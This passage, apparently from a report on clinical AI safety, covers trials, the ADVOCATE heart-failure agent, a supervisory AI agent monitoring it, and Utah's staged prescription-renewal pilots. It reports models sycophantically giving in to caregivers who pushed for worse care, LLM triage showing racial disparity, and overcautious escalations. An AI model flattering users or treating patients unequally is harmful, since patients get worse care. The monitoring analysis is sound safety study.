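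*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Experts again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

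One reason may be that clinicians often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts judged the clinician's choice to follow the advice or not unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This casts doubt on any guarantee that relies on clinicians to tell the software's good suggestions from its bad ones.

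Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. For the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had it, the clean-record formula gives an upper bound of about 1 serious harm in 1,600 patients. That bound applies to care in which a clinician made every decision. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial should not count as evidence of equal safety. Detecting modest differences in rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients.

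So the trial is weak evidence about rare harm, but quite good evidence that the tool neither greatly increases nor greatly reduces treatment failure. Anyone who had seen only the experts' ratings would probably have expected a clear benefit.

### Good test scores and ordinary users

When a chatbot advises the public directly, there is no clinician between its advice and the patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as the sudden onset of a severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in these scenarios. Some had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly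 a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a condition.

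In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but they also included wrong ones, and users were poor at telling which were right. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received a suggestion to lie down in a dark room.

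Neither of the easier ways to test a chatbot would have revealed this. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well users did, and in some cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients also gave better results than tests with real people. The study by Mishra and colleagues may overstate performance for the same reason, because it used simulated caregivers, and real ones may leave out and misunderstand more.

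The participants weren't ill, and someone who is actually frightened might try harder or think less clearly. The three models are also far behind those of December 2026, which may be better at asking for missing details. But the older models could already identify most of the relevant conditions, so more medical knowledge alone would not close the gap. The father with the feverish child needs evidence from parents who used the current version at home rather than an exam score.

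### ADVOCATE, a standard for autonomous heart care

The US government has published one of the most detailed standards so far for software that treats patients by itself. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds the ADVOCATE programme to develop an AI agent for people with heart failure, whose hearts can't pump enough blood for the body's needs. The agent would talk to patients, read their records and data from their wearable devices, and change some prescriptions without a clinician approving each change.

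ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), divides the work into three phases over 39 months. In the first 12 months, teams build prototypes, and an independent evaluator compares them with cardiologists on made-up patient data. In the next 12, people consult the improved agents, and the evaluator compares the results with those of cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after either of these phases. In the last 15 months, health systems randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events.

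| Requirement | End of first phase | End of second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | Non-inferior to cardiologists on synthetic data | Non-inferior to cardiologists with simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious errors | Below 5% | Below 3% |

In September 2026, ARPA-H announced three teams for the care agent, one for a supervisory agent to monitor it, and two groups of health systems to test the agents. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the independent evaluator. Kaiser Permanente, one of the testers, will also use shadow mode, in which an agent makes decisions that nobody carries out, so researchers can check them safely.

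We can't easily judge whether a 3% limit on serious errors is strict, because the list of requirements doesn't define a serious error or say what the 3% is a percentage of. Hodson (2026) explains in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* that heart failure treatment uses four classes of medicine, which clinicians introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. If 3% of dose decisions contained a serious error and a patient needed ten such decisions, about 26% of patients would experience at least one error. If the 3% covers a patient's whole treatment, the limit is much stricter. The chief medical officer of Atman, one of the three teams, warns in the same article that a single wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department.

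The 3% limit seems acceptable for admitting a system to a closely supervised trial, but far too high for letting it treat patients alone. The limit applies to simulated patients, so errors in this test harm no one. The evaluator will deliberately include unusual and difficult cases, on which cardiologists may also make serious errors. Usual care also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Atman cites patient registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of at least three of the four drug classes, and nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist.

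The requirements don't state a minimum number of test cases, which matters as much as the limit on errors. An agent that made two serious errors in 100 cases would score 2% and pass, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3%, an agent would need to complete 99 cases in a row without a serious error.

The randomised studies should be more informative, because bad outcomes are common in heart failure. If 20% of patients are admitted to hospital during the study, a trial with about 1,600 patients in each group could show that the agent raises this rate by no more than four percentage points. Such a trial is far more feasible than one of routine renewals, and it measures an outcome that patients care about. But it would probably miss a fatal error that affects one patient in 10,000.

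For errors that rare, the evidence has to include reasons to expect safety as well as a count of failures. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* invites teams to propose safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Atman's design suits this approach because a language model talks to the patient and interprets records, but a separate program with more than 9,000 fixed clinical criteria makes the treatment decisions. Cardiologists can inspect those criteria, including the ones for situations too rare to appear in any trial. They would still need to test how often the language model passes on the wrong facts, because a correct rule will produce a dangerous dose if the patient says she takes potassium tablets and the model fails to record it.

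## Limits and supervision while the system is in use

Tests before launch will miss some rare errors, so a clinic also needs ways to block bad decisions before they reach patients and to quickly detect any that get through. Engineers can prove that software obeys certain simple limits. For most other things that matter in care, the clinic depends on people and other software to notice mistakes, and both will miss some.

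### One dose change, from suggestion to patient

Suppose the man on blood-pressure tablets takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day, and his home readings have been high for a month. A language model reads his records, exchanges a few messages with him and suggests 20 mg. Lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in people with weak kidneys. Patients must not take it with sacubitril, a heart failure drug, because the combination can cause swelling that blocks the airway. In a careful design, the suggestion passes through several checks, shown here with made-up limits.

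| Check | What stops or reverses the change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted scope | The clinic has not authorised the system to raise this drug in this kind of patient | A patient whose records put him in the wrong group |
| Rule check | The new dose is above 40 mg, he takes sacubitril, or his last potassium test is high or over three months old | A drug he got from another clinic |
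| Uncertainty check | His readings conflict, or several models disagree about the dose | A mistake that every model makes |
| Escalation | No clinician picks up the case in time, so the dose stays at 10 mg | A patient who gets worse while he waits |
| Human review | A nurse or doctor disagrees | An error that looks plausible to a busy reader |
| Later audit | A blood test after two weeks, or a review of past decisions, reveals a problem | Harm that happens before anyone looks |

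*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, recommends explicit thresholds that determine which actions a system may carry out automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate. For example, a clinic might let the system raise a dose from 10 mg to 20 mg on its own but require a doctor's approval for 40 mg.

The uncertainty check is hard to build because a language model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. One approach is to compare the outputs of several models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) developed a monitoring system for radiology that uses a group of models to estimate how much to trust each prediction of another AI tool. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they were trained on the same data, since they may make the same mistakes.

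Blocking an action can be unsafe. If the man's potassium comes back high and the system proposes stopping his lisinopril, holding the change until Monday leaves him on a drug that may be harming him. The clinic therefore has to decide, for each type of action, what the system should do when nobody answers a request for approval.

### What a proof can cover

A proof can show that a limit holds in every case, including those nobody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components that such a guarantee needs. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody has to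 understand how the AI works internally, as long as the verifier can check its outputs.

A dose limit suits this method well. Engineers can put a small program between the language model and the pharmacy to refuse any order above 40 mg a day and any order for a patient whose medication list includes sacubitril. They can then prove that the program does this for every possible input. The proof needs almost no world model because it concerns only the program's input data and the orders it outputs.

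But the patient cares about what happens to him, and that is harder to prove. He might add the new tablets to old ones in his cupboard, or take sacubitril from a hospital whose records the clinic can't see. A proof that he will never take too much would need a model of his behaviour, and a proof that his potassium will stay safe would need a model of his kidneys. Such models are sometimes wrong, and the errors add up. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

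(1 − ε)^n

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong each day, a proof covering a year guarantees safety with a probability of only about 69%. The true probability of safety could be much higher, since many wrong predictions do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

Engineers can't prove that a system treats the man with respect, because nobody can specify what that requires. They could prove that it asks his permission before each change, waits for his answer and never messages him at night, but it could still wear him down until he agreed to something he didn't want, which few people would consider respectful. These rules are proxies for respect, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal once a capable system optimises for it. They consider even "harm" difficult to formalise, because people disagree about borderline cases and the effects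 of advice depend on many facts about the world.

The paper's medical example shows how much work remains. It describes a diagnostic agent whose specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and whose world model covers the human body and its environment. These goals are reasonable, but a verifier can't use them until someone expresses them mathematically.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong proofs about complex physical systems are unlikely to be available soon. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Explicit assumptions help an expert who can inspect the model, but they help a patient much less if he is told only that the system is "proven safe".

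Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which employed Dalrymple at the time of the paper, has backed a £59 million programme on these methods. AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This makes the verifier easier to build, but the methods still need a specification of good care and an accurate model of the patient. The closest designs in care are more modest and rely on fixed rules that clinicians can read.

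### Separating conversation from clinical authority

UpDoc, one of the three companies building a heart failure agent for the US government's ADVOCATE programme, separates the part that talks to patients from the part that has authority over treatment. According to ARPA-H, the agency that runs the programme, a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. Pennic (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* that the company already had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for software that adjusts insulin doses.

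This design offers some protection against the sycophancy that Mishra and colleagues found, where models gave in to caregivers who kept asking for worse care. A caregiver may persuade the language model to propose an unsuitable drug, but a rule that forbids the drug will still apply.

Atman, another of the companies, uses its rules to choose the treatment as well as to check it. Hodson reports that the rules include 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses, and that the system records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. A system whose rules only check proposals can let through a poor choice that no rule forbids. When the rules make the choice, doctors can see exactly why the patient got a drug, but the system can't respond well to a situation that the people who wrote the rules didn't think of.

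Both designs depend on accurate facts. *The Feed* (2026), a newsletter on health technology, objects that many hospitals' records contain overlapping and contradictory definitions of heart disease, so an agent has to pick one to act on. A rule against raising a dose in patients with heart failure will protect different people depending on which definition it uses. Developers can reduce the problem by having the agent take potassium results directly from the laboratory and stop when data are missing.

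A rule layer that checks only orders also can't block bad advice. If the man mentions chest pain and the language model tells him it is probably indigestion, there is no order to check. The layer can't detect when the system fails to propose a needed change, either. UpDoc's rules may cover some of these cases, depending on what counts as an "action", so a hospital should ask the company which messages the rules check.

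### Safety cases and permission to act

A clinic needs a way to judge whether these safeguards are good enough together. One option is a safety case, the kind of written argument that ADVOCATE's teams were free to propose. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that writing a safety case can expose unstated assumptions.

For the lisinopril change, a developer might claim that the system causes serious harm no more often than the clinic's doctors do. The developer could argue that the program blocks forbidden orders and that a blood test two weeks later catches rising potassium before it becomes dangerous. They would then need evidence that patients have the test. If only 60% do, the argument fails, even if the software works perfectly. Because developers write the document themselves, it provides little assurance unless somebody independent can reject it.

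Liu and Liu, whose A0 to A4 scale classifies how far a system may act alone, link the safety case to an "automation scope of practice". A nurse's scope of practice defines what she may do without a doctor, and the automated version records a system's permissions and the conditions under which they apply. The safety case connects those permissions to evidence from the particular place where the system works. If the conditions stop holding, the clinic can withhold an action, downgrade it to a level with more human control, or suspend it. An invented scope of practice for the blood-pressure system might include these responses:

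| What changes | Response |
|---|---|
| The laboratory connection fails | Withhold all dose increases until it works again |
| Doctors reverse more than 5% of the decisions they audit | Downgrade, so that a clinician approves each change |
| The developer replaces the language model | Suspend until the new version passes the clinic's tests |
| A patient develops kidney disease | End delegation for that patient |

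*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests that institutions set the initial permissions by dividing the work into small tasks and assigning each to one of four tiers. The strictest tier is for decisions that must stay with a physician. Institutions would then require more review when an error could be severe or irreversible, the system is uncertain, or fairness between groups is at stake.

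The last row of the table reflects a concern in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, which points out that an unchanged system can become unsuitable because the patient has changed. The paper proposes that the safety case include criteria for reducing, renewing or ending a system's authority over a particular patient. This seems especially important for older people, whose health can change a lot in a year.

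Withdrawing a system's permission works only if somebody can take over its work. A clinic that has reassigned all its renewal nurses can't go back to human approval immediately, and it may be tempted to keep an unsafe system running. So the scope of practice should also specify who would do the work if permission is withdrawn.

### Human review as a guarantee

Many of these safeguards leave the final decision to a clinician, but AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, calls the "human-in-the-loop" idea "widely endorsed but poorly defined". *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* adds that existing frameworks don't make clear what level of review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft Utah law from November defines meaningful review as a licensed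 provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The draft also recognises systems that act before a provider reviews the case, or without meaningful review at all. Approving cases in bulk would not meet the definition, but a clinician who reviews each case can still miss an error.

People supervising a system may miss its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice without checking it enough. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, asked 26 British GPs to prescribe for 20 imaginary patients, before and after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. After seeing the advice, the GPs changed a wrong decision to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right decision to a wrong one in 5.2%. The advice improved their decisions overall, but they did not reliably catch its errors.

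The effect was larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), a study of 27 radiologists. They rated breast X-rays after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real products are probably wrong less often, but it may be harder to stay alert for rarer errors.

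The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes the effects of wrong AI advice worse. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not increase that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study was small, and time limits in an online experiment may not resemble the pressure at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

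Clinicians also dismiss warnings they should heed. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, which is partly why clinicians stop reading them. A system that escalates too many cases can therefore make human review less effective.

If a nurse spends one minute on each prescription renewal and one in 1,000 contains a harmful error, she would see an error about once every 17 hours of checking. After hundreds of correct renewals, she would probably miss some of the errors. A clinic could measure how many she catches by adding known errors to her queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons in baggage scans. If she catches 70% of them, the clinic can put that figure in its safety case, which is much more useful than a statement that a human reviews every decision. The clinic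 must make sure that the planted cases never reach a pharmacy.

### Loss of skill

Review also depends on clinicians keeping the skills to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find these growths. It compared procedures that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

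Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell within only three months.

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired doctors may find less. But the result is worrying enough to justify regular practice without AI, particularly where doctors are supposed to take over if the system fails. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

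The nurse can protect both her skill and her independence by choosing a dose before she sees the system's suggestion. This takes as long as doing the work without AI, so it makes more sense for a sample of cases than for all of them.

### Automated supervision

ADVOCATE's designers want to move beyond having clinicians approve each decision, so the programme includes a second AI system, the supervisory agent, which continuously monitors the heart failure agent. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to assess the risks of each action and of doing nothing, and how uncertain the heart failure agent's reasoning is. The supervisor then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the heart failure agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor triggers a hard stop and switches the agent to a safe mode.

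Stanford University is building the supervisor, called STEWARD, to work in three stages, each using more computing power than the last. It first filters out unusual cases, then screens the rest against rules, and finally uses an auditing agent to research a decision in depth and support each claim with reasons that people can inspect. *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026) describes checks that compare the patient and the recommendation with clinical trial data, and that verify medical history, doses and drug interactions. The lisinopril change would probably need mostly simple comparisons, and the in-depth audit would make more sense for a patient with several interacting illnesses.

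Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, told Vuong that a case can have several right answers, so the team concentrates on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones. Detecting wrong answers is easier than choosing the best treatment, but still not easy. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to score above 95% at judging the clinical agent's accuracy by the end of the project's second year. If the supervisor classified both right and wrong decisions correctly 95% of the time, and 30 of 1,000 dose changes were wrong, it would stop about 28 of the wrong changes and about 49 of the 970 right ones. Nearly two thirds of the 77 cases sent to clinicians would be false alarms, and one or two wrong changes would still reach patients.

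Even that result requires the two systems to fail independently. If half of the 30 errors came from a misreading that both systems shared, the supervisor would miss all 15, and about 16 wrong changes would get through instead of one or two. ARPA-H requires the teams to keep the supervisor technically independent of the agent and to develop its model separately. That may be hard, because OpenAI is a partner in both UpDoc's project and Stanford's, according to Pennic and Vuong. The two systems may not use the same underlying model, but a hospital should find out whether they do.

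Somebody also has to check the supervisor. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate it independently, and the FDA would have to qualify it as a tool for assessing medical devices. But these evaluations happen at particular times, and the supervisor has to work every day. A third AI system added to watch it would also need checking. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes investigators who needed AI to read the enormous logs of other AI agents and then doubted whether its reports were true. Ultimately, people have to check a sample of the supervisor's decisions, including cases where it did not intervene, and compare them with what happened to the patients.

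### Finding errors afterwards

A random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, an audit of 100 decisions has only about a 10% chance of including one. Auditors will learn more from cases where the patient ended up in hospital, a doctor later reversed the decision, or the supervisor and the agent disagreed. They still need some random cases, because otherwise they will find only the kinds of error they already look for.

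Some problems are invisible in any single decision. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October study, *Disparity Laundering*, of 20 teams of language models that triaged emergency patients. The teams were given two versions of the same case, which differed only in whether the patient was "male" or "Black male". In 57 of 60 runs they treated the Black patient as more urgent, and in the other three they treated both the same. A reviewer who saw either version alone might have found the decision reasonable, and the teams could pass the usual checks on their members' accuracy and group averages. To find this kind of error, auditors have to change one detail of a case and run it again, which is much easier with software than with a human doctor.

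Many hospitals may not monitor AI at all after they start using it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal system for clinicians to keep overseeing it after launch. The sample is small, and some of the studies may have had such a system without describing it.

How soon an audit has to happen depends on how fast the harm develops. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable that matters, and notes that this delay grows as systems become more autonomous. After a small dose increase, checking a patient's potassium within two weeks may be soon enough. If a chatbot tells him to ignore his chest pain, somebody has to notice within minutes. A monthly review of conversations would be too late for him, though it could help later patients.

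## How medical regulators grant autonomy in stages

Under staged authorisation, a regulator allows an AI system to do more only as its record under supervision shows that it performs safely. Utah was the first American state to try this, with software that may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Britain may adopt something similar, while American federal law and the EU's AI Act rely more on checks before a product reaches the market.

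### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

In January 2026, Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a network of doctors, began renewing prescriptions in Utah, a task state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for the state to set such rules aside temporarily so that a company can test a product, which is called a regulatory sandbox. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division agreed to take no action against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreed procedure, but the state did not license the software.

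A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of their pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks the national prescription database Surescripts for a more recent dose. It asks the patient how well the drug is working and whether they have had any side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses or recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must escalate complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

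A May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes a list of about 190 common long-term medicines. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It is still broad enough to include both lisinopril and a combination containing sacubitril, which patients must not take together, so the system has to detect when somebody on one has since started the other. It also includes the dementia drugs donepezil and memantine. Some people who take them will be poor at reporting side effects, and the assessment depends heavily on what the patient reports.

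### The three phases

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three steps.

| Phase | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases each quarter | Afterwards |

Published accounts disagree about the first number because the rule changed. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics was already reporting 250 renewals in each drug class when the pilot launched. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state later amended the criterion. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the Office approves.

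The change makes phase one much longer. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If each class counts as a group, doctors will have to check more than 2,000 renewals in advance instead of about 250. The change also prevents the company from earning permission to renew blood thinners by renewing many vitamin D prescriptions.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase, and sampling begins only in phase three.

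The agreement is much vaguer about how well the system must perform. It lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including how often doctors agree with the system and how many requests it approves, but sets no pass mark for any of these. The Office decides whether the results are good enough, which lets it use judgement, but nobody outside the Office can check whether it applied the standard it had in mind at the start.

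### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

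The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Because the company needs good results to advance, it matters that the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The 97% figure is also less impressive because of how the cases were reviewed. Second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the score but not lower it. If they had also checked the 91% that the first doctors approved and questioned 9% of those, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the renewals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors without mentioning the two reviewers.

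But 91% may be about as high as agreement can go. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Officials judged that the disagreements generally carried only mild risks. An earlier update, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. The Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

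The remaining 3% matter more in later phases. Of 1,000 recommended renewals, about 30 would be cases where two doctors in a row wanted more information. In phase one a doctor can ask for the missing blood test, but in phase three the tablets are dispensed, and a random 5–10% sample would include only two or three of the 30 cases.

The escalation results could also lead Doctronic to change the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but the earlier agreement rate would not cover cases that the tuned system approves and the tested one passed to doctors. The Office seems aware of this. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it called overcaution welcome in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce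 it.

### The medical board's demand for suspension

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signers had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

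The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They pointed out that the Board's role was advisory and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

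*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, but in phase one a doctor had to approve each renewal. That requirement is a good answer to the Board's argument that each refill needs clinical judgement, but the answer is weaker for phases two and three, when no doctor exercises that judgement before the patient gets the tablets.

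The Board still had some influence, and it now has a working group that discusses proposals with the Office. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had also publicly questioned particular drugs, and the May memo proposed stricter rules for several of them. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. The Office later removed flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a headache drug.

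### Renewing without the full medical record

The May memo also addressed a more basic problem, which was incomplete patient information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney results, blood pressure, or a hospital doctor's note about stopping a drug. The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or offer a free video visit before renewing a prescription. It recommended encouraging patients to accept one of these, while letting those who declined continue without either.

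The Office argued mainly that ordinary care often relies on no more information than the pilot does. Busy clinics approve refills in batches, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill from their own records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The Office acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because pharmacists and emergency doctors meet their patients, and old results matter most in long-term illness.

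The memo is less convincing when it argues that full records would improve safety only slightly. It first argues that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine monitoring. But it also describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood-pressure drugs, and the list includes metformin and lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The memo also points out that doctors review every renewal in phase one, but that protection is temporary by design.

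### Later pilots with pass marks

Utah's agreement with Legion Health on psychiatric medicines is narrower and more precise. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's system can renew long-term drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the case to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctors have to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, reviewed in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards.

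Agreement of more than 98% out of 250 allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing, compared with about 89% for a system with a true rate of 99%, so the test separates the two fairly well. Measured agreement of 97% would fail, as would Doctronic's 91%, although the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way.

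If doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a company can still meet a pass mark of 98% agreement. That is fine if it does so by handling only easy cases, but not if its reviewers approve almost everything. Agreement is also a poor substitute for counting injuries, and 250 cases are far too few to reveal rare injuries.

The state has since gone beyond renewals by letting Nolla Health's system diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams for it. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must never have missed a mandatory stopping rule, such as the one for pregnancy. A lower pass mark makes sense here because doctors may reasonably choose different creams and a poor choice usually does little damage. The Office says it demands more evidence as the possible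 harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

The system in the acne pilot can also lose autonomy. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. The automatic return is valuable because no official has to decide, possibly under pressure from the company, that one bad case is serious enough to justify it.

### Scope creep and the draft law

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the Doctronic pilot in JAMA Health Forum. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. It also reports her concern about "scope creep", where a vendor may be able to change a system substantially once people have accepted it, with much less scrutiny than it faced at first. Mello is on the state's list of advisers on healthcare AI, so the Office has at least sought advice from a critic.

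The agreement partly supports her second concern. Doctronic needs the state's written approval to add a drug, and it hopes to add more. But the agreement also describes continuously improving the software, including by training it on clinical outcomes. No clause requires the system to return to phase one after an update, so a new version could operate under permission granted to an older one.

The state's draft law of 24 November would give the arrangement a firmer legal basis. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews the case only after the system has acted. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe with no meaningful review. The last two could operate only under a sandbox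 agreement.

The draft also lists checks that don't count as meaningful review, including checking a sample, checking after the patient has received the output, and letting an action go ahead unless a clinician stops it. Phases two and three rely on these checks. Doctronic could still use them, but neither the state nor the company could describe them as a doctor reviewing the patient's case.

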